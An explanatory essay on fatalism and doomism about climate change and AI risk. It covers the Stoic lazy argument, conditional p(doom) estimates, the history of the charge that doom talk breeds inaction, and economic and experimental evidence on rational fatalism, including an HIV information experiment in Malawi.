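# Fatalism and doomism: when accepting a catastrophic threat leads to inaction

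## What does it mean to accept a threat and still do nothing?

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Doomism is fatalism about a civilisation-wide catastrophe, the belief that the disaster is coming and it is too late to prevent or limit it. Critics accuse people of doomism for talking hopelessly about climate change or for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Their objection is usually practical. JA Westenberg, in *A Soft-Landing Manual for the Second Gilded Age*, calls talk of an inevitable robot apocalypse "a form of political paralysis", because people who think the future is already determined do not organise, vote or fight.

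That sounds plausible, but it runs together several things a person might believe and several things a person might do.

### From threat to action

People who act against a threat because of what they believe about it normally hold five beliefs: the threat is real, it is severe, it is likely enough to bother with, something could reduce it, and action by them or a group they belong to would help reduce it. Someone who lacks any one of these beliefs no longer has that reason to act, though people do sometimes carry on out of duty, habit or loyalty to their friends.

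Denial breaks this chain at the start. Someone who thinks that carbon dioxide does not warm the planet has no reason to consider whether solar power would help. Fatalism leaves the beliefs about the threat intact, often at full strength, and breaks the chain at its last two links. If nothing could reduce the threat, then no one's actions could help reduce it. Psychologists call the beliefs at this end of the chain efficacy beliefs. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would reduce the threat, self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group can.

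A denier and a fatalist may behave the same way for opposite reasons. More evidence that the threat is real might persuade the denier, but it gives the fatalist, who already believes this, no reason to act.

People are often unconcerned about AI for reasons unrelated to despair. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, about common objections to work on AI safety. 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 35% that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. These percentages are rough because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied. Experts who agree with these objections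 think the danger is remote, small or easy to handle. Field didn't ask whether it is too late, so the results don't show how many experts are fatalists.

### Four attitudes behind the word "doomer"

Field gives "doomer" as an example of name-calling in the online debate about AI. People use the word for those with at least four different attitudes. Here is what someone with each attitude might say.

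| Attitude | About climate change | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is fixed | "Warming will destroy civilisation however fast emissions fall." | "Superintelligent AI will kill everyone, and no law or research can change that." |
| Action would work, but mine is negligible | "Cutting emissions would limit the damage, but my flights make no difference." | "A treaty could prevent the disaster, but my letter to a senator won't bring one about." |
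| Action would work, but others will not act | "The world could still cut emissions quickly, but the big emitters never will." | "A halt would keep us safe, but the companies and governments in the race will never agree to one." |
| Disaster is likely but avoidable (alarm) | "We are heading for terrible warming unless governments cut emissions now." | "AI will probably kill us if the race goes on, so governments should stop the race." |

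Only the person who thinks that the outcome is fixed is a fatalist in the strict sense. The traveller who shrugs about their own flights believes that something would work and doubts only their own share in it. They may well be right about the size of that share. Whether it follows that they should do nothing is another matter, since a tiny chance of tipping a very large outcome can be worth an afternoon's effort. (This is also different from rational fatalism, which means taking fewer precautions because the risk looks so high that one more precaution barely lowers it.)

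The belief that others will not act can produce as much resignation as strict fatalism, but different news would overturn it. A signed and enforced treaty would refute someone who said governments would never agree to one, but it would not change the mind of someone who thinks no treaty can help. The belief that others will not act can also be self-fulfilling, because a large movement cannot form if everyone who would join it stays home expecting nobody else to turn up.

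Alarm doesn't interrupt any of the steps between accepting a threat and acting on it. An alarmed person can think the odds are terrible and therefore have a strong motive to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, so a reader who fully accepts it can consistently conclude that people should make sure nobody builds it.

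### The lazy argument

The step from "it is going to happen" to "there is no point in doing anything" is very old. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, and Cicero, in *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942), sets it out with the example of a sick man. It goes like this:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether you call a doctor or not.
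2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether you call a doctor or not.
3. Either your recovery or your failure to recover is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The same argument applies to just about any future event, and so to everything anybody does, as Bailly points out in *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of university course notes on Stoicism. Because it is so general, the Stoics' opponents used it against them. The Stoics believed in fate, and the argument seemed to show that people who believe in fate have no reason to do anything. Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". It can start instead from the thought that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. The worry that people would live by the argument is also old. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that anyone persuaded by it could end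 up in a life of inaction, which is more or less what critics of doomism fear today.

Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, replied by separating two kinds of fact. Some facts are simple, such as that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. Others are complex, because they include the means by which they come about. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, you cannot add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", since that is how he will come to have the son. Likewise, it makes no sense to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus held that in such cases the outcome and the means are fated together, or "condestinate" in Rackham's translation. In the same way, when someone recovers from an illness, calling the doctor can be as much fated as getting better.

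This reply works because the first premise contains two claims. The claim that you will recover if you are fated to recover is trivially true, but nothing about fate supports the further claim that you would recover even without the doctor. If it was settled long ago that the patient would call a doctor on Tuesday, take the medicine and live, then it was certain all along that the patient would live. Yet without the medicine, the patient would have died. An outcome can be certain and still depend on what somebody does. The entry on fatalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reply "exactly right" as an answer to the claim that seeing the doctor is futile. It grants, though, that fatalism may raise other problems for deliberation, and that it is surprisingly hard to say where the version without the word "fate" goes wrong.

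Cicero also reports an objection from Carneades, a later sceptic who thought this whole way of arguing was careless. Carneades argued that if earlier causes settle everything, then nothing is in our power, and yet something plainly is. This is a serious worry about free will, but it doesn't affect Chrysippus's point about doctors. A patient who wants to live, and whose life depends on the medicine, has a reason to send for the doctor whether or not people have free will.

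Chrysippus allowed that some facts, such as the day of Socrates's death, are simple, meaning that they hold whatever anyone does. If a catastrophe is like that, trying to prevent it is a waste of time. A fatalist about climate or AI therefore has to show that the catastrophe does not depend on anything people could still do. That takes evidence about physics, engineering or politics, and a high probability of disaster is not enough. The answer can also differ between outcomes. A particular temperature limit may be out of reach while the amount of warming beyond it still depends on emissions.

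### What a p(doom) leaves out

People who discuss AI risk often sum up their view as p(doom), their stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates vary widely. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at effectively zero. Some of that variation may come from people answering different questions. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several things the term can mean, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that, if someone builds AGI, we die shortly afterward.

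For the question of fatalism, the important difference is between conditional and unconditional forecasts. A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption of some course of action, such as "if nothing changes". An unconditional forecast averages over what people will in fact do. Take someone who thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 90% if the race to build more powerful AI continues and 20% under an agreed halt, and who puts the chance of a halt at 25%. Their overall figure is

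0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 90% = 5% + 67.5% = 72.5%.

This person has strong reason to campaign for a halt, even though their 72.5% risk estimate sounds like a reason to despair when quoted alone. They think a halt would cut the risk by 70 percentage points, so each percentage point added to the chance of a halt would lower the overall risk by 0.7 of a point.

A second person might think that the chance of catastrophe is 72.5% with or without a halt. Their p(doom) is the same as the first person's, but if they think that no other measure would make a difference either, they have nothing to campaign for. A third person might agree with the first about what a halt would achieve but put the chance of getting one at 1%. Their p(doom) is 89.3%, and it is higher because they are pessimistic about governments. So we cannot tell from someone's p(doom) alone whether they are a fatalist. We would need to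 know how far apart their conditional forecasts are, and roughly how much they think they or their group could shift the odds of the better course.

(There is a complication. A world whose governments manage to agree on a halt is probably more careful in other ways too, and part of the 70-point gap may come from that general care. The arithmetic above assumes that the halt itself does all the work.)

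Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom). In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people with the same figure may have wildly different models of the world, and says one wants "action-conditional doom" instead. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The post recommends at least separating the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. One commenter objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could badly overstate the danger, and that readers will mistake it for a prediction anyway. That warning seems fair, since a conditional forecast is only useful if people remember the condition.

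Another commenter, who thinks nobody could reliably control a superintelligence, shows how alarm can turn into fatalism when the facts change. If AGI needs far more computing power than current systems have, the commenter says, a permanent global halt enforced by China and the United States would be enough. If somebody could build it for under $50 million from ideas that fit in a few papers, perhaps no policy would be enough. The commenter would be equally frightened in both cases, but might have nothing to demand in the second.

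### Three kinds of action

"Doing nothing" can also mean different things, depending on whether the missing response is personal behaviour, political action or policy support. Personal behaviour is what people do in their own lives, like flying less. Political action includes protests, petitions and donations. Policy support is stated approval of a law or measure, which a respondent can give in a survey without giving anything up.

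Researchers have to measure personal behaviour, political action and policy support separately because they depend on different beliefs. A traveller who thinks their own flights make no difference has little reason to give them up, but good reason to favour a carbon tax that would change millions of people's flights. Someone who expects governments never to act may approve of a treaty but not join a protest for it. A campaigner may even recycle less to spend more time campaigning. If researchers average all of this into one "engagement" score, a fall in one kind of action can cancel out a rise in another. The problem is worse with AI because most people can do hardly anything in their personal lives to lower the risk of extinction, and giving up chatbots is not comparable to giving up flying. For the general public, nearly all the responses of interest are political action and policy support.

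### Three links in the charge

The charge against doom talk joins together three claims about cause and effect:

- Doom messages make people fatalistic.
- Fatalistic beliefs make people act less.
- Doom messages make people act less.

The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, because a message can affect people in more than one way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people read a frightening article about AI. Ten of them decide that nothing can be done and drop out of a campaign, while twenty who had never thought about the subject get worried and join it. The article has made some people fatalistic, and their fatalism has made them act less, but the campaign has still gained a net ten members. Readers might also find the article so exaggerated that they stop listening, and do less without becoming fatalistic.

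The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test how a message affects beliefs or actions by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with people who didn't see it. Beliefs are harder to assign at random, so the evidence that fatalists are less likely to act comes from surveys, which show only a correlation. Inaction may lead to fatalism, since a person who has never done anything about climate change may find it comforting to believe that nothing would have helped.

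## Where did the charge that doom talk breeds inaction come from?

The charge took its present form in July 2017, when the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth" in *New York* magazine. He described how warming could bring lethal heat, collapsing harvests, plagues and perpetual war by the end of the century. Critics of the environmental movement had complained about exaggeration for decades, and they did so again. A writer for Reason (2017), a libertarian magazine, quoted his own 1993 book on "apocalypse abusers" who pass off worst cases as balanced forecasts. But the complaint that lasted came from a climate scientist who wanted governments to do more.

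Michael Mann (2017), then a professor at Penn State University, objected to "this sort of doomist framing" in *Fear Won't Save Us*, a statement he first posted on Facebook. Wallace-Wells had interviewed him for the article. Mann thought that Wallace-Wells exaggerated the near-term threat from frozen methane. He also said that Wallace-Wells had misread a study of satellite data as showing that the planet was warming twice as fast as scientists had thought, when it had only corrected one record that used to show less warming than the others. Mann was also concerned about the effect on readers, and argued that overstating the science feeds "a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness".

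Mann gave examples to support his complaint about accuracy but no evidence for his claim about paralysis. Other scientists broadly agreed with him about accuracy. Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* collected their reviews and gave the article a credibility score of −0.7.

The article was also probably not doomist. Wallace-Wells predicted that parts of the Earth would become close to uninhabitable "absent a significant adjustment to how billions of humans conduct their lives". Because this forecast was conditional, the article was closer to alarm than to fatalism. Mann's summary, that climate change "will render the Earth uninhabitable", left out the condition and the word "parts", though the article's title could easily be read that way. A defender writing in MR Online replied that Wallace-Wells was only describing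 what could happen if people stopped acting. According to Guernica, by the time Wallace-Wells turned the article into a book in 2019, experts who had once called it over the top were appearing beside him on television to support his claims.

A climate campaigner put the charge more bluntly in HuffPost, writing that "fatalism is fatal to action". The campaigner blamed articles like Wallace-Wells's for the number of young people who think it is too late, and cited an Ipsos poll in which 61% agreed that they hear much more about the harm from climate change than about progress in reducing it. The poll measured what people remember hearing, so it doesn't show that the bad news made anyone a fatalist, or that the fatalists did less than anyone else.

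### Bendell and Franzen

The next two authors went further than Wallace-Wells and wrote that people could no longer prevent the disaster.

In *Deep Adaptation*, Jem Bendell (2018), then a professor of sustainability at the University of Cumbria, asked readers to reconsider their work and lives in the face of "an inevitable near term social collapse due to climate change". Bendell says at the start of the paper that reviewers for an academic journal had turned it down, and the university released it in its own series instead. According to a summary by the local climate group CovCAN, also titled *Deep Adaptation*, he expected the basic functioning of societies to be disrupted in less than ten years, with hunger, disease and war reaching rich countries too. He concluded that trying to make companies greener had become pointless, and that people should work out how to reduce harm and avoid making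 matters worse.

This is doomism, but Bendell is a fatalist only about whether societies will collapse. He thinks the amount of suffering still depends on what people do.

The American novelist Jonathan Franzen reached a far bigger audience with a *New Yorker* essay, *What If We Stopped Pretending?* (Franzen, 2019). He argued that the world will warm by more than two degrees Celsius and that people should admit it. He treated two degrees as roughly the point of no return, after which feedbacks would send the climate out of control. To stay below it, he wrote, every major polluting country would have to shut down much of its energy and transport infrastructure, governments would have to spend huge sums without waste, and voters would have to accept high taxes and a lower standard of living without revolting. He imagined many versions of the future and found none in which all of this happened.

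Most of that argument is about politics and human nature. Franzen allowed that catastrophe is "theoretically" avoidable but denied that people will avoid it. So his position is closer to the view that action would work but others won't act than to the view that the outcome is fixed. His subtitle gave a different impression, with its statement that the climate apocalypse is coming and that "we can't prevent it".

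He also gave reasons to keep cutting emissions. Half measures are better than none, Franzen wrote, because they would make the near-term effects less severe and delay the point of no return. He thought that preventing one devastating hurricane would justify the effort, and that wasting a finite resource would be wrong even if conserving it achieved nothing. But he opposed staking everything on cutting emissions, since a billion dollars spent on high-speed trains can't be spent on preparing for floods or helping refugees. He wanted people to protect elections, courts and a free press, which a hotter world will strain, and to fight for local causes they could win, such as a farm in Santa Cruz that employs homeless people.

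Franzen's essay angered critics. Current Affairs' *Franzen’s Privileged Climate Resignation Is Deadly And Useless* (2019) summarized it as "We're doomed so just garden and be nice". This omits what he wrote about emissions, but the essay does turn rather quickly from a planetary emergency to organic vegetables. *Fight for Climate Action or “Stop Pretending”?*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, described defeatism as a "passive, rationalizing cousin to climate denialism". Franzen had already made a similar charge against his opponents, writing that progressives who talk of "stopping" climate change are also in denial.

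### How doomism came to be "the new denialism"

By 2021, critics of doom talk commonly compared it to climate denial. Ketan Joshi, a writer on climate policy, called doomism "the new denialism", as Szumer (2021) reports in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation*. Mann devoted a chapter of his book *The New Climate War* to "messengers of doom".

Mann argues that doomism has the same effect as denial. As the evidence for warming piled up, fewer people could believe that it wasn't happening. But anyone who wants to keep selling coal and oil only needs the public not to demand change, and people who have given up demand it no more than people who see no problem. In a 2022 interview quoted in Storyfa's *How to talk to a climate doomer* (2024), Mann said that science still leaves hope of averting the worst, so it would be tragic to despair "at the very moment where we most need to act".

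A complete fatalist is as convenient for an oil company as a climate denier. It is an empirical question whether many people are that fatalistic, and whether writers like Franzen made them so.

Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, gave the charge an academic form. The ten researchers wanted a catalogue of arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They began by listing the arguments they knew from their own work as social scientists. Then they refined the list using written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature on climate and energy bills from 2013 to 2018, along with selected news and media content from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They ended up with twelve arguments, which they sorted by the question to which each one answers "no":

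| Question | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Other countries emit more than we do |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | New technology will soon fix it |
| Is it desirable to act, given the costs? | Emphasise the downsides | Climate policy will hurt the poor |
| Is it still possible to limit climate change? | Surrender | It is too late |

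The surrender category contains two arguments. The first, "change is impossible", is that politics, society or human nature will defeat any strong climate policy. The second, "doomism", is that catastrophe is already locked in and anything people do now is too little, too late. The example given for doomism is Franzen's subtitle.

Franzen's essay is a poor example of doomism as "Discourses of Climate Delay" describes it. According to the paper, doomism implies that cutting emissions is futile and leaves adaptation, or trust in God, as the only response. The essay's subtitle could be read that way, but Franzen argues in the essay for cutting emissions, and his reasons for expecting failure mostly fit the paper's separate category, "change is impossible". The misclassification matters because the two arguments take different evidence to answer, as do strict fatalism and the belief that others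 will not act.

Lamb and colleagues wrote that people may use these arguments in good faith and that the arguments often contain partial truths. Still, the term "discourse of delay" suggests that the arguments cause delay, which their method could not establish because a list of arguments doesn't show what listeners do after hearing them.

### Do fossil-fuel companies promote fatalism?

Joshi also called doomism "the new fossil fuel profit protectionism". That could mean that fossil-fuel companies gain when people give up, or that they set out to make people give up. The first claim is plausible if fatalism reduces political pressure, but the second needs evidence of a deliberate effort, such as an advertisement, a payment or an internal memo.

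The examples in *Discourses of climate delay* offer little support for the second. The researchers quote or cite the industry repeatedly in the three categories other than surrender. BP encouraged people to work out their personal carbon footprints. The head of the oil exporters' group OPEC presented his industry as part of the solution, and the American Petroleum Institute spent tens of millions of dollars advertising "cleaner" fossil fuels. A director of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council warned that people would starve if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow. But the two statements the researchers quote at length for surrender are from opinion pieces in the *New York Times* and the *New Yorker*.

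This is unsurprising, because an oil company that told people civilisation was about to collapse would be admitting that its product had ruined the world. "We are part of the solution" is a much better advertisement. Drilled, a news outlet that investigates the fossil-fuel industry, suggests more modestly that the industry benefits from fatalism spread by journalists. Introducing an interview with Hanna Morris about mainstream climate coverage, it says that media elites who think they are confronting the crisis might be helping to stop a hopeful mass movement, which the industry wants to prevent. This doesn't rule out a quiet campaign to promote despair, but anyone who alleges one should be able to say who ran it.

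### What is it too late for?

The accusers' claims about the physics are much better supported. Damage grows with each increment of warming, so 2.5 degrees is worse than 2.3 and better than 3. Warming should also roughly stop once net greenhouse gas emissions reach zero. RealClearPolicy's *Climate Doomism* (2021) quotes the historian Dagomar Degroot as saying that if emissions fall to what natural systems and perhaps new technologies can absorb, "the Earth will soon stop warming". How soon depends on natural variability and on what happens to aerosols, the polluting particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

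This surprises people who think of warming as something already "in the pipeline". The oceans do take a long time to warm up fully, which by itself would push temperatures higher for decades after emissions ended. But oceans and plants also go on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which pulls temperatures down, and the two effects roughly cancel. (The planet doesn't cool back to where it started, and the seas keep rising for centuries.)

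Nearly all future warming depends on future emissions, so it is not too late to limit the harm. If the world misses the two-degree target, people can still decide whether warming stops at 2.3 degrees or reaches 3. Stuart (2026) argues in *Rejecting Climate Doomism* that every fraction of a degree avoided saves lives. Chris Brierley, a climate scientist at University College London, similarly says in the Big Issue's *Doomism about climate change is a privilege we can't afford* that cutting emissions now would stop things from getting worse.

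Franzen's weakest claim is that, in the long run, it probably makes no difference how far the world overshoots two degrees. Governments chose two degrees as a target, and scientists have not found a single point there at which the whole climate runs away. Franzen would be right if there were such a point. KQED's *Jonathan Franzen Says It’s Too Late for Us on Climate Change* describes how critics, including climate scientists, disputed his account of the science when the essay came out.

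It is still too late for some things. Nobody can bring back an extinct species or a melted glacier on any timescale that matters to us, and particular ice sheets or forests may have their own thresholds. A temperature target can also become politically unreachable well before it is physically unreachable. The physics refutes the claim that cutting emissions would no longer help, but not the claim that governments will never get emissions to zero, and it only partly answers Bendell, whose prediction is about how societies cope with the warming they get.

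### Suzuki and the replies to the charge

David Suzuki, the Canadian broadcaster and environmentalist, showed how easily these meanings can be confused. Legree (2025), in *‘It’s too late’*, interviewed him for the news site iPolitics in July 2025, with a headline saying that the fight against climate change is lost. Suzuki recalled a 1988 conference at which delegates ranked global warming as a threat second only to nuclear war. He said the world would not have today's problem if it had acted on the conference's conclusions, but "now, it is too late."

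Seth Klein, a Canadian climate campaigner, was watching a Disney show with his ten-year-old son when the headline appeared on his laptop. Klein, in *Is Suzuki right that it's 'too late'?*, recalls that the boy was shocked and that he could only stammer that it was complicated. Greenpeace Canada worried about adults as well. Greenpeace's *From frustration to action* warned that the finality of Suzuki's words risked pushing people into hopelessness "to the point of inaction or worse, apathy", though it also granted that some would find his honesty a relief. (Researchers later surveyed Canadians to find out whether the message had caught on, as Ross, in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, reports.)

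Suzuki hadn't given up. Stringer-Holden (2025) reports in *No, David Suzuki hasn’t given up on the climate fight* that within days he was explaining that he wanted environmentalists to put less effort into forcing change through legal, political and economic systems and more into community action. In Ricochet's *David Suzuki refuses to give young people hopium about the future*, he thinks it is too late to save most living species, and too late to stop the world from heating further, since people are still emitting greenhouse gases. The claim about species is a very bleak and contestable forecast, but the claim about heating describes what follows from continued emissions, which gives people a reason to end them.

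Bendell, Franzen and Suzuki all want people to act, and their first reply to the charge is that critics ignore this. Bendell has an unusually good case, because the magazine that published Mazza's essay against fatalism, *Coming Back from Climate Doomism*, later added a note conceding that it sometimes misrepresented Bendell's claims. But the critics can fairly reply that community farms and disaster preparation help people live with warming while doing little to limit it, and that if everyone followed Suzuki out of national politics, there would be less pressure for the laws that cut emissions fastest.

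A second reply is that the label shames people for grieving. Bendell disputes the writer Alex Steffen's remark that "Despair is never helpful", arguing that many wisdom traditions give despair an important place and that people who lose someone or receive a terminal diagnosis sometimes grow from it. *Too Late to Panic?*, an academic study of authors it calls "eco-miserabilists", similarly argues that their mourning can express a hope of its own and deserves an even-handed hearing. Activists answer on moral grounds. Dominique Palmer, a climate justice campaigner, told the Big Issue that people on the front lines can't switch off because they are trying to survive. That may be a good reason not to give up, but it doesn't show whether reading a bleak essay makes people give up.

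Franzen replied that it is patronising to hide the truth in case it discourages people. He compared activists who do so to religious leaders who fear that nobody will behave well without the promise of heaven, and said that in his experience unbelievers love their neighbours just as much as believers do. Seán Schmitz, a researcher at a sustainability institute in Potsdam, agreed with him. His *Giving up false hope* (2019) suggests that Franzen's fatalism may inspire more thought and action than unrealistic optimism does. *Climate Doomerism*, published by Common Dreams, is more confident, and predicts that a few people will give up while far more "will take this message and fight back".

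### The claim that nobody had tested

Mann expects bleak writing to paralyse readers, while Franzen expects most of them to keep acting. Each bases this on his own impression of people.

Studies of media coverage can show how severe it is, but they cannot settle this question. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from the six assessment reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), their official summaries and the coverage in ten American and British news outlets. The summaries tended towards the severe end of the technical evidence, and the news coverage was more severe still, though both stayed within the ranges that scientists accepted. This lends some support to the old complaint about emphasis. But severity scores don't measure fatalism, because a reporter can choose the worst figure in the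 range and still write that emissions cuts would help.

Academic journals have continued to publish the accusation as though the effect were known. *I have no future* (2025), a comment article in *Environmental Sociology*, calls doomism dangerous because it produces "a state of despair that undermines action". It recommends four messages in response: doomism rests on a misreading of the science, limiting warming can still save a great deal, more people support climate action than most of us think, and the crisis could prompt a change to a fairer society. These are sensible things to tell a fatalist, especially the third, which addresses people who have given up because they expect no one else to act. But countering doomism only produces more action if doomism was holding people back.

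Lamb and colleagues wrote that doomist statements "can result in a paralysing state of shock and resignation", citing an editorial. In their conclusion, they acknowledged that their analysis did not reveal the adverse effects of these arguments on climate politics, and said it was critical to investigate how far the arguments influence behaviour and policy preferences. Neither they nor Mann, in his 2017 statement, had compared people who read a text like Franzen's with similar people who did not.

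## When does a higher risk make it reasonable to do less?

Mann and Franzen disagreed about how readers react to a bleak forecast. It also matters how readers ought to react, because some people who do little about a high risk may be reasoning well. Learning that a disaster is likelier than you thought can give you more or less reason to act against it, and you can work out which with simple arithmetic.

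### Why the level of a risk doesn't settle the matter

The value of an action that might prevent a disaster is

stakes × [P(disaster without the action) − P(disaster with it)] − cost.

Here P means probability, and the stakes are how bad the disaster would be, in the same units as the cost.

Suppose a town would lose £100 million in a flood and could build a wall for £1 million. If the wall cuts the chance of a flood by two percentage points, whether from 90% to 88% or from 3% to 1%, it saves £2 million on average and is worth building. If it only cuts the chance from 90% to 89.5%, it saves £500,000 on average and isn't worth building. A 90% chance of a flood is therefore not enough on its own to justify either building the wall or giving up on it.

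The level of risk matters indirectly because it limits how much the risk can be reduced. A 3% risk can't fall by more than three percentage points, so a higher risk leaves more room for improvement. But a risk is often high because many different things could each cause the disaster, and then removing one of them may reduce the risk very little.

### How one more precaution becomes pointless

In *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, the economist Kremer (1996) argued that a higher risk of HIV gives people with little sexual activity a reason to cut back, but may make very active people fatalistic, so that they cut back only slightly or even become more active.

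This can happen because a person can only catch HIV once. Suppose that someone will have n exposures to a virus whatever they decide today, and that each exposure has an independent chance r of infecting them. Their chance of escaping all n is (1 − r)^n. One further exposure harms them only if they would have escaped all the others and this one infects them, so it adds

r × (1 − r)^n

to their total risk. A rise in r pushes the two parts of this expression in opposite directions. The extra exposure becomes more dangerous, but it also becomes more likely that the person is infected anyway. The expression changes at the rate (1 − r)^(n−1) × [1 − (n + 1)r], which is positive until r = 1/(n + 1) and negative from there on. So the extra exposure matters most when r = 1/(n + 1), and above that point a higher risk gives the person less reason to avoid it.

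With ten other exposures, the peak is at one in eleven, or about 9.1%.

| Risk per exposure | Total risk saved by avoiding one of the eleven | Total risk saved by avoiding all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 points | 10.5 points |
| 5% | 3.0 points | 43.1 points |
| 9.1% | 3.5 points | 65.0 points |
| 20% | 2.1 points | 91.4 points |
| 50% | 0.05 points | 99.95 points |

Someone who faces many exposures and thinks each carries a 50% risk gains almost nothing by avoiding one of them. If avoiding it would mean giving up any real pleasure or going to any real trouble, they are right not to bother. This is called rational fatalism, and it doesn't involve a mistake or despair.

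O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Some Issues from Behavioral Economics*, used the same formula to study young people who repeatedly choose whether to do something fun and dangerous. They found that fatalism has limits. If a teenager never has unprotected sex, hearing that it is riskier than she thought won't make her start, because the news makes any amount of it less worthwhile. Only people who were already going to do a fair amount might respond by doing more. They might also switch to something worse. For example, some young couples who learn that condoms don't fully prevent pregnancy may stop using them.

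In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, people choose less of a risky activity when the possible harm is worse. Fatalism appears only when the probability of harm rises. Campaigners who want to frighten people often stress both severity and probability, but for someone with many exposures, a higher probability can increase the activity that a worse harm would reduce.

The result also requires that the harm be all-or-nothing, so that a second infection adds little or nothing to the first, and that the probability of harm be substantial at the amount of activity people would plausibly choose. O'Donoghue and Rabin said they had no strong sense of whether realistic risks and pleasures would make such fatalism important among fully rational people. They thought it more likely among people with weak self-control, who expect to give in again later and so see less point in resisting now.

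### Why a high risk favours sweeping action

A high risk weakens the case for a small precaution but strengthens the case for a sweeping one, which a fatalist could miss by thinking about one exposure at a time. As the last column of the table shows, avoiding all eleven exposures lowers the total risk by 43 percentage points when each carries a 5% chance of infection, and by almost 100 when each carries 50%.

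At 50% per exposure, nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding the last few exposures. Cutting eleven exposures to five lowers the total risk by only about 3 points, because five are almost certainly enough to infect you. Cutting them to one lowers the total risk to 50%, and avoiding that one removes the rest. So a person who decides about each exposure separately, taking the other ten as given, will find that no single exposure is worth avoiding. They will then almost certainly get infected, although deciding to avoid all eleven together would have kept them safe.

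They may not be able to avoid all eleven exposures. If three are out of their control, avoiding the other eight lowers their chance of infection by about 29 percentage points when the risk is 5% per exposure. At 50% per exposure, it lowers it by only 12.5 points, because the three unavoidable exposures will probably infect them anyway. A high risk therefore favours sweeping action only if that action removes nearly all of the exposures. A fatalist who thinks a large part of the danger is beyond anyone's control can accept this arithmetic and still see little point in a big effort.

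### What happened when people in Malawi learned that HIV was less contagious

The best test of rational fatalism comes from the Zomba district of southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. The median person in the comparison group thought that a single unprotected sex act with a randomly chosen partner carried a 4 in 10 chance of infection. The true risk is about 1 in 1,000 per act, even with an infected partner. A school textbook may have contributed to the overestimate, since its only example of transmission was a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

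In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2022) randomly chose 70 villages and had interviewers tell people in half of them the actual risk of infection from a year of regular unprotected sex with an infected partner, which is about 10%. The interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually experienced adults in 2012 and found 1,292 of them again one to four months later. The information lowered people's estimates of the risk by nearly 40 percentage points, both for a year of sex with an infected partner and for a single act.

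If people simply take more risks when risks are lower, everyone should have responded by having more sex. On average they did, by about 11%, or roughly one extra sex act every six weeks according to Kerwin's account on the World Bank's development blog. But rational fatalism implies that those with the most exaggerated fears should have less sex, because once they learn that they aren't doomed to catch HIV, being careful is worth the trouble again.

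Kerwin sorted people into ten equal-sized groups by how risky they thought sex was before the experiment. In the group that thought it was riskiest, the information reduced sexual activity by 49%. In the other nine groups, activity rose by 15% on average. The fall in the highest-risk-belief group would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001), and it also appeared in other measures of activity, such as the number of partners in the past month. People in this group who heard the information were also about 25 percentage points more likely to report having had an HIV test since the first survey.

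The proposed mechanism also has some support. People with many past exposures should be more fatalistic, because they have more reason to think that it is already too late. Among the most fearful, those who had been more sexually active than the median before the experiment cut back nearly three times as much as those who had been less active. The evidence on whether people thought they already had HIV is weaker. In the abstract for an earlier version of *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2018) reported stronger fatalism among people who thought they might be infected, but in the 2022 version the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In *How Beliefs About HIV Status Affect Risky Behaviors*, De Paula, Shapira and Todd used survey data from Malawi from 2004 and 2006 and found that people who came to think they were less likely to have HIV had fewer extramarital affairs,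 though their condom use didn't change.

The striking result in Kerwin's experiment, however, rests on 112 people's reports of their own sexual behaviour. By the follow-up survey, the members of this group who had heard the information averaged 0.9 sex acts a week, against 2.6 for those who hadn't. Part of that gap arose because those who hadn't heard it became more active, going from 1.9 acts a week to 2.6. Kerwin considers this consistent with fatalism, but it could also be noise in a small group. Kerwin randomised only the information, not people's earlier fears, and the most fearful people were older and had been sexually active for longer. The pattern remained after Kerwin adjusted for these differences, though some unmeasured difference could still explain part of it.

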